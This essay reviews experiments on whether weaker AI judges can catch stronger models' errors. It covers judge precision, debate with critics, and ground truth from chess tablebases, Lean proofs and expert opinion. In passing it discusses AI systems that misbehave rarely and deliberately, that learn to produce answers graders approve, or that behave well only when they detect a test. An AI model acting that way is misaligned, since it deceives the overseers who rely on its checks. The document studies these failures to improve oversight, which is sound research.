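A fairly good judge can be nearly useless when errors are rare, because most of its rejections are mistaken. This follows from the formula for precision, so it doesn't depend on chess, but AI systems often make too many errors on hard tasks for it to apply. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B gave wrong answers to 26.3% of the programming problems. A judge that detected 90% of those errors and wrongly rejected 1% of the correct answers would be right in 97% of its rejections. If the model improved until only one answer in 10,000 was wrong, the same judge would be right in less than 1% of its rejections.

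A supervisor is more likely to face this problem in routine work, or with a system that deliberately misbehaves only once in thousands of tasks.

False alarms also do less harm in some settings than in chess. A chess player who rejects a correct move has to find another, which may be worse. But when developers use a judge's verdicts to train a model, rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, as Elasky and colleagues point out. A judge that raises many false alarms could therefore be useful in training, provided it doesn't keep rejecting the same kind of good answer. If it rejected every correct answer that looked odd, the model would learn to stop giving such answers.

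### Arguing across a wide gap in skill

In the two Deception Chess games, advisers fell back on general principles when the player was too weak to follow the moves. Showing that a chess move is wrong can take a long sequence of exact replies, whereas a single input on which a program fails may be enough to show that the program is wrong.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic can help a weaker model judge answers to programming and logic problems. A strong model proposed an answer, and a second copy of it, the critic, decided whether to agree and explained why. The two then exchanged further arguments, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, other judges saw the answer alone or with only the proposer's defense of it. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, later added mathematics problems.

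Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge who accepts every answer scores badly. A perfect score is 1.

| Subject | Proposer and judge | Answer alone | One-sided defence | Critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
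| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

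Where debate helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the original programming and logic experiments, the judges that benefited accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers after a debate than after a one-sided defence, without rejecting noticeably more of the right ones.

Debate helped the more capable pairs. Elasky and colleagues also count gpt-oss in mathematics as a success, because the judge did better with debate than with a one-sided defence, in which only the proposer argued for its answer. But that judge did just as well when it was given only the answer. The one-sided defence made the judge worse in all three mathematics pairs, and the researchers' reading of the transcripts suggests that it led judges to agree with wrong answers.

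The judge seems to need some minimum level of ability, but it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one logic puzzle in eight, yet it judged answers very well with a critic's help. Elasky and colleagues propose that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's objections. The weaker judges tended to summarise the objections instead, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Elasky and colleagues present these conditions as a hypothesis because the original study had only five pairs of models.

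Even a capable judge may have depended heavily on the critic. In the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which accounts for some of the difference. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge mostly approved the critic's verdict, although they had told it to check the answer itself.

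One reader objected that the set-up was a "scaffolded grader" rather than real debate, because nobody had to argue for a false answer. The researchers agree that it is not adversarial. Their results show that a weak judge can use a good critic, but not that the judge could resist a dishonest one.

The difficulty of arguing with a much weaker judge carries over to these tasks, but in a different form. The weakest judges treated objections as opinions to report, even when they could have tested them, rather than getting confused by competing principles. A short, concrete objection therefore helps only if the judge checks it.

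### Solutions, proofs and opinions

All these experiments need reference answers to compare with the judges' verdicts, and those answers vary in quality. Elasky and colleagues found that computer-generated labels in existing datasets were often wrong. They abandoned three collections of problems because the answers were poor. One of these was APPS, from which Engels and colleagues took the programs for Backdoor Code.

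An exhaustive solution is the most complete kind of ground truth because it covers every position, including those the player gets wrong. But it exists only for small, fully specified problems.

Machine-checked proofs can provide ground truth for much more than solved game positions. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already checked, so a reader who cannot follow the proof can still know that the theorem is true. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz passed on the news in November of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, and planned to cover it the following week. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859.

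The reader still has to check that the theorem is the intended one. *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a continuing forum thread, discusses another AI proof from 2026, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenAI researchers told the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that an internal model had proved that solutions can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Lean can check the proof of such a statement, but a person has to notice that the statement includes an outside force.

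Proofs also leave some claims unsettled, whereas a tablebase gives the result of every position it covers. If Lean rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true, and researchers can't mark a judge's answer on a claim that nobody has proved or disproved. They could still test judges on claims already proved or disproved in Lean, by showing them ordinary written arguments for those claims and hiding the formal version. They would need false claims as well as true ones, and could get them by changing a theorem's statement until it can be disproved.

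Much important work has neither kind of answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert opinion to test whether AI systems can judge plans for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, with about six minutes per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, other researchers agreed with a researcher's preference only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

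The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences in 60% of the pairs, and no other model was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better.

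The transcripts show some of the reasons the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which discussion can correct. More careful reading would not settle the 23% of cases in which they had different expectations, such as about how well a technique would work, or the 21% in which they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

An answer key made of opinions also limits what a judge can score. Suppose each researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

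$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is 0.77 when q is about 0.87. On this simple model, a judge who always picked the better proposal would score only 87%. If researchers share the same biases, they could agree just as often while being right less often, and a model that imitated them could outscore the perfect judge. Schut and colleagues had the same problem when they marked grandmasters against AlphaZero's moves.

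An expert's opinion can't reveal that a model has chosen better than the expert. Researchers can avoid this limit where results can decide the score. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on their taste in experimental research, where the outcome can show which choice was better.

TASTE has a partial check that doesn't depend on opinion. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. The better proposal is the same in either order, so this is a contradiction of the kind Fluri and colleagues found in chess evaluations. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) also relied on opinion when they labelled 1,099 machine-learning proposals with reviewers' scores, but they audited the proposals against the original papers.

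### What games leave out

Chess has fixed rules and a goal that everyone accepts. In other tasks, deciding what counts as success can be the hardest part. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) suggests giving AI systems safety problems with an easily checked numerical score, but notes that people still have to decide which scores are worth improving. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI systems try to reduce failures such as deception, as measured by public tests. The AI systems' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers. Because a model can improve on one test without improving in general, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also checked the methods on a held-out test and in longer conversations.

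The reply to this objection is that a judge who can't recognise a mistake when the goal is clear will hardly do better when the goal is also in doubt. But this assumes that the work is as hard to check as chess, and a program with an obvious failing input is much easier to check. No experiment on solved positions can remove the objection, because a position can be solved only if the rules and the goal are fixed.

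Small endings differ from full games, so judges' scores on endings may not predict how they do on earlier positions. Connect Four could be used to test this because it is solved from the first move to the last. An experimenter could test judges on late positions, use the scores to predict how they will do on early ones, and check the predictions using the exact solutions. If the predictions failed even in this small game, there would be little reason to apply scores from chess endings to the middlegame.

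An ordinary engine gives no reasons for its moves, while a language model can explain its advice, and the explanation may expose an error or hide it. An experimenter could have a language model recommend moves in solved positions and show its explanations to only half the judges. Any difference in detection and false alarm rates between the two groups would measure the effect of the explanations.

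A more serious limitation is that an engine's training rewards it for winning, so nothing in that process makes its mistakes convincing to people. Developers often train language models on the approval of people or other models, which can reward an answer for seeming right. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when this isn't what the user intended. If training removes the errors that a judge notices and leaves those it misses, a detection rate measured on an engine's mistakes will overestimate how often the judge catches a language model's mistakes.

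Researchers could test this by training an adviser on solved positions and rewarding it whenever a judge accepts its move, whether or not the move is sound. They could then use the tablebase to check whether the adviser learned to play better or to make mistakes the judge is more likely to accept. This would address much of the objection, but not the case of a system that behaves well only when it detects a test.

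A mistake in a game does no lasting harm, so judges may take less care than they would at work. An experimenter can partly correct for this with unequal penalties. If a judge loses 100 points for accepting a mistake and 1 point for rejecting a correct move, the judge should reject any move with more than a 1 in 101 chance (about 1%) of being a mistake. Such penalties would show whether judges can become more cautious without rejecting almost everything, but they can't reproduce the pressure of a decision that might injure someone.

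The lack of harm is also an advantage, because it allows very large tests. Engels and colleagues compare AI oversight with aviation, where the United States requires fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that a judge accepts fewer than one mistake in 100,000, an experimenter would need the judge to reject about 300,000 mistakes in a row. People could not judge that many positions, but an AI judge could, and a tablebase can supply the mistakes.
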